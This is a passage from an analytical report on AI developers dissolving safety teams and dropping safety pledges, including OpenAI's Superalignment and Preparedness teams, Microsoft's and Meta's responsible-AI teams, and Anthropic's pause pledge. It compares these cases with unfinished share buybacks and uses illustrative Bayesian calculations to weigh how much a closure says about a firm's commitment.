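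These committees restore part of what a central team offered, because they can bring together information about different risks. They still depend on what the specialists tell them. The advisory group is made up of OpenAI staff, whom the company had not publicly named when it published the framework in 2025, and under that framework top management can reject the group's advice. The board committee is further from commercial pressures and has had the power to delay launches since 2024, but its members do not run the tests.

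OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November document, OpenAI accepts that asking for stronger evidence during training will slow its releases. If OpenAI keeps to this, it will be making a sacrifice that outsiders may eventually be able to see in its release dates.

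OpenAI can also rewrite these rules, though it had not publicly done so in the first few days after publishing them. It has cut back written commitments before. When it released the second version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but noticed that it dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. He could find that change by comparing two public documents, but outsiders learned that the Preparedness team might no longer exist only through a leak to the Financial Times.

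## Safety teams and announced programs cut at other companies

If most companies close their safety teams within a few years, the four closures at OpenAI reveal little about OpenAI in particular. AI companies have left too few public records to calculate how often such teams close. The next best evidence is a handful of closures at other companies and a much larger body of research on share buybacks, another kind of corporate promise.

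### Closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

The teams these companies closed in 2022 and 2023 mostly worked on algorithmic fairness and the harms of existing products, so they were more like OpenAI's product safety groups than its Superalignment team.

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in autumn 2022 and soon began layoffs. He planned to cut about 3,700 of 7,000 jobs, according to Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)*, which cites Bloomberg. Gizmodo learned from team members' posts that the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was among the first cut. According to VentureBeat, the team worked to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent and fair.

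Musk was cutting about half the company and removing some units entirely, so the ethics team might well have been closed even if he had chosen units at random. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how he valued its work compared with Twitter's other work. The team was also in trouble before he took over. According to ForkLog, its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had said a week earlier that the group had paused its work because of the coming sale and that "we were told clearly not to rock the boat".

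Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 percent of its staff, the following week. VentureBeat reports that they included the entire 50-person Probability research group, which worked on subjects like chip design and ranking rather than safety.

Microsoft's case looks more targeted. Its ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other jobs and left about seven, according to 80 Level. John Montgomery, a vice president, assured the rest that the team was "evolving", not disappearing. On 6 March 2023 they learned in a Zoom meeting that Microsoft was closing the team.

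Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the story, reports that the closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs cut about 5% of Microsoft's employees but everyone left on this team, so general cost-cutting can't be the whole explanation. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, attributes the closure largely to pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, when Microsoft wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers faster.

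Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules for its AI projects, and said its overall spending on responsible AI was rising. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a company statement praising the "trailblazing work" of the team it had cut. Current and former employees told Platformer that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to make sure its principles shaped product design. Both accounts could be true, because a company can hire more people to write rules while employing fewer to apply them.

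The Microsoft team had lost about three-quarters of its members five months before its closure made headlines. A company that wanted to avoid attention would shrink a team before closing it, but so would a company that kept changing its mind.

Meta closed two teams. In September 2022, two months before its mass layoffs, it ended Responsible Innovation, which considered the possible harms of Meta's products. A vice president had publicly praised the team a year earlier (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The other team, Responsible AI, worked on problems such as bias in Meta's models. Meta first moved it from the central AI division to a department that builds tools for nonprofits, in a reorganisation meant to bring AI research closer to products (DeepLearning.AI, *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*).

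In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which relies on reporting by The Information. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

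Meta's case is the closest match to the end of Superalignment. Meta wasn't making general layoffs that month, the team's members apparently kept jobs at the company, and it gave much the same explanation as OpenAI did six months later. The similarity is evidence that OpenAI did something other large companies do when they want more people building products. The practice may still be harmful, since Meta moved people from a team that examined its models to a group that had to ship them.

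### The pause pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

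In Quek's terms, the old pledge tied Anthropic's hands. It cost almost nothing to make, unlike a team with salaries and chips, and would have become expensive only when a model became too capable for its safeguards. Until then, observers' only reason to believe the pledge was that Anthropic would damage its reputation by abandoning it. Anthropic publicly accepted some of that damage when it dropped the pledge, and anyone could compare the old document with the new one. Outsiders could not make a similar comparison for the chip budget of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

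A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals do not, the world gets the same technology a little later from developers that may take less care, and the company that paused loses its influence. Rosenstock's description of safe development as a collective action problem supports this. But a lead is hardest to hold when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to skip safeguards, so the new condition releases Anthropic when the pledge would have been most useful. The same competition existed when Anthropic first made the promise. Either it misjudged how strong the pressure would become or it had not meant the pledge to hold under pressure, and it isn't clear from the revision alone which is true.

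### Share buybacks that companies announce and do not finish

In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares from shareholders. Most buybacks are open-market programs, in which the company announces how many shares it intends to buy on the stock exchange but can choose when to buy them, or not buy them at all. Baker, Veit and Powell observe in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that share prices typically rise on the announcement. The company gets this benefit before it spends any money on the shares, as a developer benefits from announcing a safety team before it pays for one.

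Researchers have studied thousands of share buyback programs because share counts, unlike safety budgets, usually appear in company accounts. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) followed 450 American programs, and *Noisy Signaling through Open Market Share Repurchase Programs* (Chemmanur, 2018) used a later sample. *Stock Buyback Motivations and Consequences* (Chen and Obizhaeva, 2022) collected estimates from several countries.

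| Programs | What the figure measures | Share of the announced buyback completed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1981–1990 (Stephens and Weisbach) | Average within three years | 74–82% |
| The same study, as Chen and Obizhaeva cite it | Median | Below 50% |
| United States, later sample (Chemmanur) | Average within one year | 80% |
| Canada (Chen and Obizhaeva) | Median | 28.6% |
| United Kingdom (Chen and Obizhaeva) | Estimated rate | 37% |

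Both figures in the first two rows could be right, despite the gap between them, if a few firms bought far more than they announced. For example, if five firms complete 20, 30, 45, 60 and 220 percent of their programs, the average is 75 percent but the median is only 45 percent. The two figures may also be based on different ways of counting, since American firms did not have to report their purchases precisely at the time.

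Chen and Obizhaeva cite a finding that 24 percent of American buyback programs between 1985 and 2012 led to no purchases in the financial year they were announced. Some firms presumably announced late in the year and bought shares in the next one.

### Why firms fall short

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tried to explain which firms carry out their buyback plans. In the late 1980s, investors were pressing American companies to show that managers did not waste shareholders' money. Buybacks were a popular response because they take spare cash out of managers' hands. A chief executive who wanted investors' approval but also wanted to keep the cash could announce a buyback and not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac call this form of under-delivery decoupling.

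Their sample was 412 large American firms, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before. For each of the five years after a firm adopted a plan, they divided the number of shares it bought by the number it could still buy under the plan. They then compared firms by how much power the chief executive had over the board. Their index combined four facts:

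- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how many shares the directors owned

Firms that announce buybacks may differ from those that do not, so Westphal and Zajac first modelled which firms adopted plans and used that model to correct their results.

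Firms with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. So did firms whose directors also sat on the boards of companies that had under-delivered, and this effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac's explanation is that directors learn from one another that a company can announce a plan, win approval and avoid the expense of carrying it out. Many of the same companies had also adopted long-term incentive plans, meant to tie executives' pay to performance, but 54 percent of those plans never granted a share. Firms that had left incentive plans unused were less likely to carry out their buybacks.

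The effect of power is small, however, and most of the variation between firms has other causes. In Westphal and Zajac's main estimate, a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average reduces purchases by about 0.4 percentage points a year, while the average firm bought 9 percent a year.

OpenAI fits the pattern loosely. Altman probably had more power over the board after he survived its attempt to fire him, and most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's compute shortage worsened from then on. But the effect in the buyback research is too small to have predicted the shortage, and Sutskever's absence is a simpler explanation.

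Financial trouble is another reason companies buy back less stock than they announced. Ikenberry, Chan and colleagues (2009) examined more than 7,600 buyback programs announced between 1980 and 2000, according to a University of Illinois release, *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*. Healthy firms bought back more shares than firms that had padded their earnings with aggressive accounting and still had a falling share price. Ikenberry thinks a few of these troubled firms were trying to mislead investors but that the vast majority of programs are well intentioned. He concedes that "there can be no smoking gun" with the methods available, because the data cover firms' actions but not their plans.

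Many firms have innocent reasons for stopping a buyback. Stephens and Weisbach found that firms bought back more stock after its price had fallen and when they had more cash. A manager who announces a buyback because the shares are cheap has less reason to continue once they are expensive. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Choubdaran Varnosfaderani used filings from 2004 to 2019 and found that firms with low completion rates later beat earnings forecasts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were bluffing because they were in trouble.

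### What carries over to safety pledges

The buyback figures suggest that companies often leave public plans unfinished. If a typical company in some samples completes less than half of an announced buyback, and most of these companies are not lying, an unfinished safety programme is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks.

The research is also evidence against the idea that observers learn to discount such announcements. In the earlier model, outsiders who expected copying gave less credit to everyone. Westphal and Zajac, citing their own related studies, report that share prices rose even when firms announced governance plans they never carried out, and that investors did not discount new buyback announcements as evidence accumulated that earlier ones were unfinished. They suggest that an investor who privately doubts a plan will still buy if she expects other investors to be enthusiastic.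 Recruits are in a different position because they cannot pass a job on to someone more trusting, as an investor can with shares. Journalists and officials may behave more like the investors.

Chemmanur's account is closer to the model. It holds that strong and weak firms both announce buybacks, so the announcement only partly distinguishes them, and investors learn more later from actual purchases and from institutions that research the firms. For a safety team, the equivalent of an actual purchase is delivered compute, which outsiders usually cannot see.

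Companies may complete more of their announced share buybacks when they have to report their purchases. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to disclose the shares they actually bought, so that investors could learn whether, and how far, a company had followed through (SEC, 2023). Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, studied 365 programs announced in 2004 and found that completion had risen, though other conditions also changed between the two periods compared. In Britain, Andriosopoulos, Andriosopoulos and Hoque (2013), in *Information disclosure, CEO overconfidence, and share buyback completion rates*, found that disclosure goes with higher completion, and that large, widely held firms with a record of finishing their buybacks tend to finish later ones. Canadian firms had to report purchases every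 month, yet their median completion rate was still below 30 percent, which suggests that reporting helps only if outsiders care about a shortfall.

Buyback announcements differ from pledges of chips to safety teams in several ways. Baker and colleagues note that it is illegal for a company to announce a larger buyback than it expects to carry out. Intent is hard to prove, but the rule gives the company's lawyers a reason to check the number. Companies don't file comparable reports with regulators on the chips their safety teams received. A promise to buy back a million shares is also clearer than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which could be read in at least four ways.

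The two promises also protect different people. Shareholders disappointed by a buyback still own a company that kept the cash. If a developer diverts compute from safety research, the company may gain while the risk falls partly on people who have no stake in it. A buyback can also lose its purpose when the share price rises, but the case for safety research gets stronger as models become more capable. Changed conditions are therefore a good excuse for an unfinished buyback and a poorer one for an unfinished alignment programme, unless the research failed or another method worked better.

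### Scoring companies on their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from them, beginning in 2023. It used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

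A company may score zero on this rubric because it did nothing or because it did the work without disclosing it, which is common in security. The scores therefore measure how open companies are about their promises at least as much as whether they keep them. OpenAI could also rank first and still have had the compute shortage Kahn describes, because the White House commitments did not include a promise of compute, which OpenAI made on its own.

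The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is newer, but its panel grades companies on their current practices, not on whether they kept particular promises. Neither project tracks safety teams over time.

### The missing denominator

No public dataset appears to record when AI companies set up safety teams, how large they were and how long they lasted. Without one, it isn't possible to calculate what share of safety teams have closed.

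Seven teams closed between September 2022 and September 2026, counting Twitter's, Microsoft's, Meta's two and the three that OpenAI acknowledges closing. If 20 teams existed at any given time during those four years, about 9 percent closed each year, and a team had a 69 percent chance of lasting all four. If there were 70, the yearly rate was 2.5 percent and the chance was 90 percent. If there were 20 and the press missed as many closures as it found, the chance was only 46 percent. Nobody knows which estimate is closest, and all of them depend on whether a fairness team at a social network counts as a safety team.

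Press coverage gives a skewed picture of safety teams. It focuses on closures, so the known cases include almost no surviving teams. Reporters hear about teams with well-known leaders and former members who talk to the press, mostly at a few American companies. A small team that was never publicly announced can close without outsiders noticing. Coverage therefore probably makes closures seem more typical of famous laboratories, and rarer elsewhere, than they really are.

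Several articles can also count as only one piece of evidence if they rely on the same report. Mackie, Meyer and 80 Level all drew on Platformer's report about Microsoft, and the accounts of Meta's split go back to The Information. When the original report is wrong or incomplete, articles based on it usually repeat the mistake. ETV Bharat changed its headline after OpenAI denied closing Preparedness, but kept a picture caption stating that OpenAI had shut the team down.

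Lists of closures also tend to omit important differences between them. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* groups Meta's reorganisation with the cuts at Twitter and Microsoft as examples of companies reducing resources for responsible AI. But Twitter laid off its team while cutting half the company, most of Microsoft's team had already moved elsewhere in the firm, and Meta's team went to work on generative AI. A useful dataset would record at least the size of the team before the cut, the share of the whole company that lost jobs in the same month, and how many members were still doing safety work a year later.

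## What a dissolution says about the original investment

Without a record of how often AI companies close safety teams, outsiders have to judge each closure by its details. A company may close a team because it never meant to fund it, changed its mind, or lost the people who made the team work, and outsiders can sometimes tell which.

### Five explanations

A company that disbands its safety team may never have been sincere and may have announced the team only for the reputation. Or it may have been sincere until its priorities changed, perhaps because a product sold better than anyone expected. The team's backers may have lost a contest for resources to colleagues who never wanted the team. Some teams depend on one or two leaders and fall apart when those leaders leave. Another part of the company may also have absorbed the work, in which case most of it continues.

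An outsider can choose between these explanations by asking what the team received before it closed, in what order events happened, where its staff and budget went, and who can still block a model release.

| Explanation | Delivery before closure | Order of events | Staff and budget afterwards | Who can still block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sincere | Short from the first quarter | Closure comes once the publicity has paid off | Staff go to products, with little budget to move | Nobody independent, before or after |
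| Priorities changed | Full at first, then falling | A commercial change comes before the cuts | Both go to the new priority | The same people on paper, who use the power less |
| Backers lost a contest | Falls when the backers lose influence | The defeat comes first, then cuts and resignations | Rival teams gain the budget | People on the winning side |
| Leaders left | Roughly as promised until they resign | Resignations come first and closure soon after | Staff scatter or follow the leaders out | Unchanged, unless the leaders held the power |
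| Work absorbed elsewhere | As promised up to the move | A plan for the move comes before any resignation | Staff do the same work with the same budget | Somebody with no less authority than before |

The most useful clue is whether the company delivered the promised resources, because only an insincere company has a reason to withhold them from the team's first quarter. Even this can mislead, since a new team that is still hiring may not need many chips.

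A delayed launch can cost a company far more than a safety team's salaries, so a company that closes a team but leaves somebody independent able to stop a launch has kept the more expensive commitment. The power to stop a launch also has to work in practice. NeuronFeed reports that at the 2026 trial Campbell, formerly of AGI Readiness, described how Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model.

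A team can dissolve for more than one reason at once. For example, people who lose an argument over chips often resign, and their team may then break up without them.

### The OpenAI cases

| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness (OpenAI denies closing it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery before closure | Far below a fifth of compute, according to Kahn's sources; exact amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
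| Order of events | Board crisis, worsening shortage, resignations, closure | Resignation and closure became public together; which decision came first is unknown | Trigger unknown | Merger of safety into research, reported closure, pause in training |
| Staff | Moved to other teams; several soon left | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams | Seven people moved to other teams | Still at OpenAI in existing teams |
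| Budget | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who could block a release afterwards | Top management; from September 2024 a board committee too | Top management and the board committee | Top management and the board committee | Top management and the board committee; who ordered the August pause is unknown |
| Best fit | Lost contest, then leaders left | Leader left, part of the work absorbed | Work absorbed, on thin evidence | Work absorbed if OpenAI is right, otherwise changed priorities |

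The most serious gap is the lack of information about budgets. OpenAI's claims of integration would be largely true if Superalignment's chips followed its researchers to their new groups, but not if the chips went to the next product.

Superalignment best fits the case of a team that lost an internal contest for resources. Most of Kahn's sources said the computing shortage worsened after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever and his influence. The resignations of May 2024 explain when the team closed, but not the shortage, which began months earlier. Only one source said the shortage went back to the beginning, as it would if OpenAI had made the promise insincerely. The shortage might also have arisen because nobody had turned the promise into a budget, since OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent.

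Absorption has some support too. Two weeks after the resignations, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. That would be a good reason for a committed firm to merge the two groups, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI planned the merger before the leaders resigned. The Information also described the new structure as giving Altman more direct power. He and the three other directors on the new safety committee made up half of the eight-person board that the committee would advise.

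Brundage helped arrange the transfer of AGI Readiness's projects, as we would expect if other teams were absorbing its work, but OpenAI named nobody to take over his advisory role. An advisory team needs the executives' attention more than money, and outsiders cannot measure attention. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes a commentator on X who reasoned that Brundage would surely have had more to tell the executives, so he must have seen that they weren't listening. That may be right, but an adviser can also leave because he thinks he has made his main points.

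In *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, Çıtak (2026) presented the end of Mission Alignment as a sequel to the end of Superalignment, although the newer team did little safety work.

The Next Web proposed a sign to watch for Preparedness, which was whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI disclosed its September pause itself, but the public learned from the Wall Street Journal that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

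### How far a closure should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer initially thinks a firm with a new safety team is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic. Each quarter, a committed firm has a 5 percent chance of closing an existing team, and an opportunistic firm has a 25 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

For the team to close in its fourth quarter, as Superalignment did, it must first survive three:

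Committed: 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.043

Opportunistic: 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105

The probability of this closure is 0.043 if the firm is committed and 0.105 if it is opportunistic, which is about 2.5 times as high. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The probability that the firm is committed falls from 50 percent to 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.105), or 29 percent. If the team instead survives all four quarters, the probabilities are 0.95⁴ for a committed firm and 0.75⁴ for an opportunistic one, and the observer should raise the estimate from 50 to 72 percent.

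Committed firms may reorganise much more often than this. By mid-August 2026, twelve executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web, and the Financial Times reported that staff were frustrated by repeated reshuffles. If a committed firm has a 15 percent chance of closing a team each quarter, a closure in the fourth quarter lowers the estimate only to 47 percent, so an observer learns almost nothing from it.

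Suppose the observer learns that the firm seriously under-delivered, which is four times as likely for an opportunistic firm as for a committed one. The estimated chance that the firm is committed falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, even if the team never closes.

| What the observer learns | Estimate if committed firms close 5% of teams a quarter | Estimate if they close 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The team closed in its first quarter | 17% | 38% |
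| The team closed in its fourth quarter | 29% | 47% |
| The team survived four quarters | 72% | 62% |
| The firm seriously under-delivered | 20% | 20% |
| It under-delivered and closed the team in the fourth quarter | 9% | 18% |

Under-delivery can therefore be more informative than closure, and probably often is. A company may close a team in a week because a leader resigned or a new executive wanted fewer departments. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so managers who kept the team short of compute passed up several chances to correct the shortage. But the factor of four is a guess. The record of unfinished share buybacks suggests that honest companies often fall short of their plans. If under-delivery is only twice as likely from an opportunistic firm as from an honest one, the estimate is 33 percent.

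Outsiders can also be more certain of a closure than of a shortage. Suppose 60 percent of opportunistic firms and 15 percent of committed ones under-deliver, and an observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that press reports of a shortage are accurate. The observer would then put the chance that the firm was committed at 30 percent, about the same as after a closure at the lower reorganisation rate. If the shortage were certain, the estimate would be 20 percent.

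The last row of the table assumes that closure and under-delivery are independent once the firm's type is known. In OpenAI's case they probably weren't, because Leike gave the shortage of compute as one of his complaints when he left, and his departure prompted the closure. An observer who already knew about the shortage should have found the closure less surprising and should not count it as a separate reason for doubt. The right figure would then be closer to 20 percent than to 9.

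The result also depends on how often firms close teams. Rough yearly rates derived from press reports are well below those assumed here. If committed firms close 1 percent of teams a quarter and opportunistic firms close 5 percent, a closure in the fourth quarter lowers the estimate to 18 percent, and four quarters of survival raise it only to 54 percent.

### Whether the same company broke the promise

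A company has no single intention, so it is misleading to call a whole firm committed or opportunistic. If control of OpenAI changed after it made the promise in July 2023, the people who broke the promise may not be the ones who made it. In that case, closing the team would not be evidence that anyone lied when the promise was made.

Control did change to some extent. After the board removed Altman in November 2023, investors led by Microsoft pressed for his return and a new board, according to Fortune (2023). New directors replaced three of the four who had voted to remove him, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, pointed out in a letter to Altman. The fourth, D'Angelo, later joined the safety committee.

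At the 2026 trial, Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, testified that there was "no one single cause" for the fight and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Fortune (2026) also reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Neither account makes safety research the main issue, though a board that distrusted its chief executive's word would have had trouble enforcing a compute pledge.

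A small change to the calculation shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a committed firm has an even chance of becoming opportunistic at the end of the second quarter, roughly when OpenAI's crisis took place. The probability that such a firm closes the team in the fourth quarter is

0.5 × 0.95³ × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95² × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.106

This is almost the same as the 0.105 for a firm that was opportunistic all along, so the chance that the firm was committed at launch stays at 50 percent, but the chance that it is committed after the closure is only 10 percent. The first number is relevant to whether OpenAI deceived its recruits in 2023, and the second to whether someone should have taken a job there in 2024.

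The objection is weaker for OpenAI than the calculation suggests, because Altman was chief executive both when the company made the pledge and when it closed the team. The board above him changed, as did the influence of the team's main backer. The disagreements also seem unlikely to have begun in November. If the team's compute depended on one person winning arguments with other executives, it probably already did in July, when OpenAI presented the pledge as a company commitment.

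A change of control may mean the individuals involved weren't dishonest, but it doesn't restore the pledge's value to recruits who had planned to stay for four years.

### How to weigh the testimony

Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from people with something to gain or lose. Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, about a month after he left, according to Fortune (2024). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he left because he "had a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. CTech reported that the company was by then worth $32 billion.

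Sutskever also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The stake gave him a financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, which makes his testimony about the memo more informative and his warm farewell in 2024 less so. However, none of this evidence concerns the team's compute.

Leike repeated his criticism of OpenAI to the Financial Times in 2026, after he had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if researchers think OpenAI is careless, which is a reason to discount that statement. His original complaint about compute is more reliable because Kahn's sources independently described a shortage, although some of them may have been Leike's friends.

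Unusually, Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, even though he stood to lose his equity. In signalling theory, this is a costly signal of sincerity, but it does not make him right about everything. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes his June 2024 statement that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, which is a judgement about attitudes. He worked on governance and may never have seen the alignment team's chip budget.

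Most company statements don't commit the company to anything, but parts of them can be checked. In 2024 OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment researchers without saying which groups would get how much compute. In 2026 it named Jain as the executive responsible for Preparedness's work. Journalists and former staff can contradict that claim, so it deserves more weight than the word "streamlining".

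### The exit agreements

The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign also affects how to interpret his colleagues' silence. According to Vox, which broke the story in May 2024 and is quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 or earlier, so OpenAI did not invent it to hide Superalignment's shortage.

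Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports Altman's promise that people who declined to sign would keep their vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the threat to take it away, but that came into doubt days later, when Vox obtained documents that he and other senior executives had signed and that contained the threat. Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman had known. His signature proves that he had the chance to know, though executives do sign papers they haven't read.

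Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel any vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses. It is unclear who the others were, and anyone still bound could not safely say so. In July the senators who asked about the 20 percent pledge also asked OpenAI to drop any other means of punishing critics, such as excluding them from private share sales. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI promised not to enforce the restrictions on criticism. It also repeated that it had never cancelled equity, which did not answer the question about share sales.

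Silence from departing researchers proved little while the agreements were in force. Suppose ten researchers leave a company, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the company starved their team of resources or treated it well. If the team was starved, each researcher independently has a 30 percent chance of complaining publicly when free to speak, but only a 3 percent chance when complaining could cost them their equity. If the team was treated well, nobody complains. If all ten say nothing, the chance that the company starved their team falls to 3 percent if they were free to speak, but only to 42 percent if they were under the agreement.

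So the quiet departures from OpenAI before May 2024 were very weak evidence that the company was keeping its promises. The agreements also make the few people who did speak out more believable, since they thought they were risking a lot of money. But they may be unrepresentative, because people with the strongest grievances are the most willing to take that risk.

### Did OpenAI stop taking catastrophic risk seriously?

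Five days after the closure became public, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company was no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and the article appeared in Lawfare, which covers law and national security.

He reasoned that because OpenAI had the best models to study and was arguably the best place in the world for safety research, people who truly feared AI would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned that research. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. He allowed that opinions inside OpenAI might have shifted, but thought it wildly irresponsible to close the team for that reason after only ten months.

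Salib concluded that OpenAI had either abandoned safety for profit or never meant its warnings. He thought the second less likely, because telling customers that a product might kill them "is not normal corporate marketing". This is a fair point, but warnings about superintelligence also appealed to the researchers OpenAI hoped to recruit and to officials deciding how far to trust it.

Salib's argument is weakest in its claim about why people leave. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Neither gave up the chance to work on the problem, so their departures are much weaker evidence than he supposed, and may show only that researchers had better places to do this work.

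Salib also treats OpenAI as having one opinion. The managers who won the competition for chips may also have feared catastrophe but thought that testing current models would do more to prevent it. According to The Decoder, Schulman, who took over Leike's role, had recently said that AGI was possible within two to three years and that OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment if it came much sooner than expected. OpenAI would have had little reason to choose him if it had stopped caring about the risk, though he was also an obvious internal candidate and left within three months.

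The broadest version of Salib's claim does not fit OpenAI's reported two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Pauses cost a frontier developer a great deal, but an opportunistic firm would also have had legal and commercial reasons to stop after such a public failure. If a committed firm had a 90 percent chance of pausing and an opportunistic one had a 60 percent chance, an observer who had put the chance of commitment at 20 percent should raise it to about 27 percent.

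The pause also came more than two years after the closure, under different pressures, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers thought in May 2024. The evidence from 2024 supports a narrower charge than Salib's, that OpenAI gave much less to research on controlling future superintelligent systems than it had led people to expect. Campbell's testimony fits this. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that OpenAI was very research-focused when she joined and "over time it became more like a product-focused organization".

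### The next pledge

Kahn wrote that his findings called into question whether OpenAI's other public commitments "should be trusted". Two months later, the senators' letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office asked for details of how OpenAI was keeping the compute pledge, not just whether it was. When the Financial Times reported the end of Preparedness in 2026, The Next Web called it the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled. The same reorganisation might have attracted little attention without the two earlier cases.

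In the earlier model, an announcement was worth 100 if everyone believed it, and a committed firm paid a net 80 to fund its team for four years. If observers think there is a 50 percent chance that the firm is committed, the announcement is worth 50. If the firm has under-delivered before and observers put that chance at 20 percent, its next announcement is worth only 20. A committed management that announces a team and funds it in full then loses 60 instead of 30, and may reasonably decide not to create a team.

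The firm can recover, but slowly. At the closure rates of 5 and 25 percent, a new team would have to last six quarters to bring the estimate back from 20 percent to 50, which is longer than Superalignment or Mission Alignment lasted. Even then, the estimate recovers only if outsiders can see that the firm is funding the team properly.

A bad record also weakens the firm's reasons to keep its next promise. Abandoning a promise hurts a firm largely by damaging its reputation, and a firm that outsiders already distrust has less reputation to lose.

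The discount may be smaller in practice. Investors kept rewarding buyback announcements after many companies had failed to complete their buybacks. OpenAI could also still recruit after Superalignment and AGI Readiness had closed. Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. Candidates who know this history may ask for more money or written guarantees, which would make the next team more expensive to start.

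A broken pledge also hurts other developers. Outsiders cannot see inside most AI companies, so they judge them by the cases they know. Suppose OpenAI's record persuades them that 40 percent of developers with new safety teams are committed to safety, rather than 50 percent. They will then trust every new announcement in the industry less, and a rival that has kept all its promises will have to spend more to persuade the same researcher to join.

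## Making a safety investment harder to withdraw

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its next announcement can raise its exit cost, which was 15 in the earlier model. That cost depended on the damage a known withdrawal would do and the chance that outsiders would discover it. The company can increase the damage by making a promise definite enough that breaking it is embarrassing or illegal, and it can increase the chance of discovery by letting outsiders see more.

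### Pledges that outsiders can check

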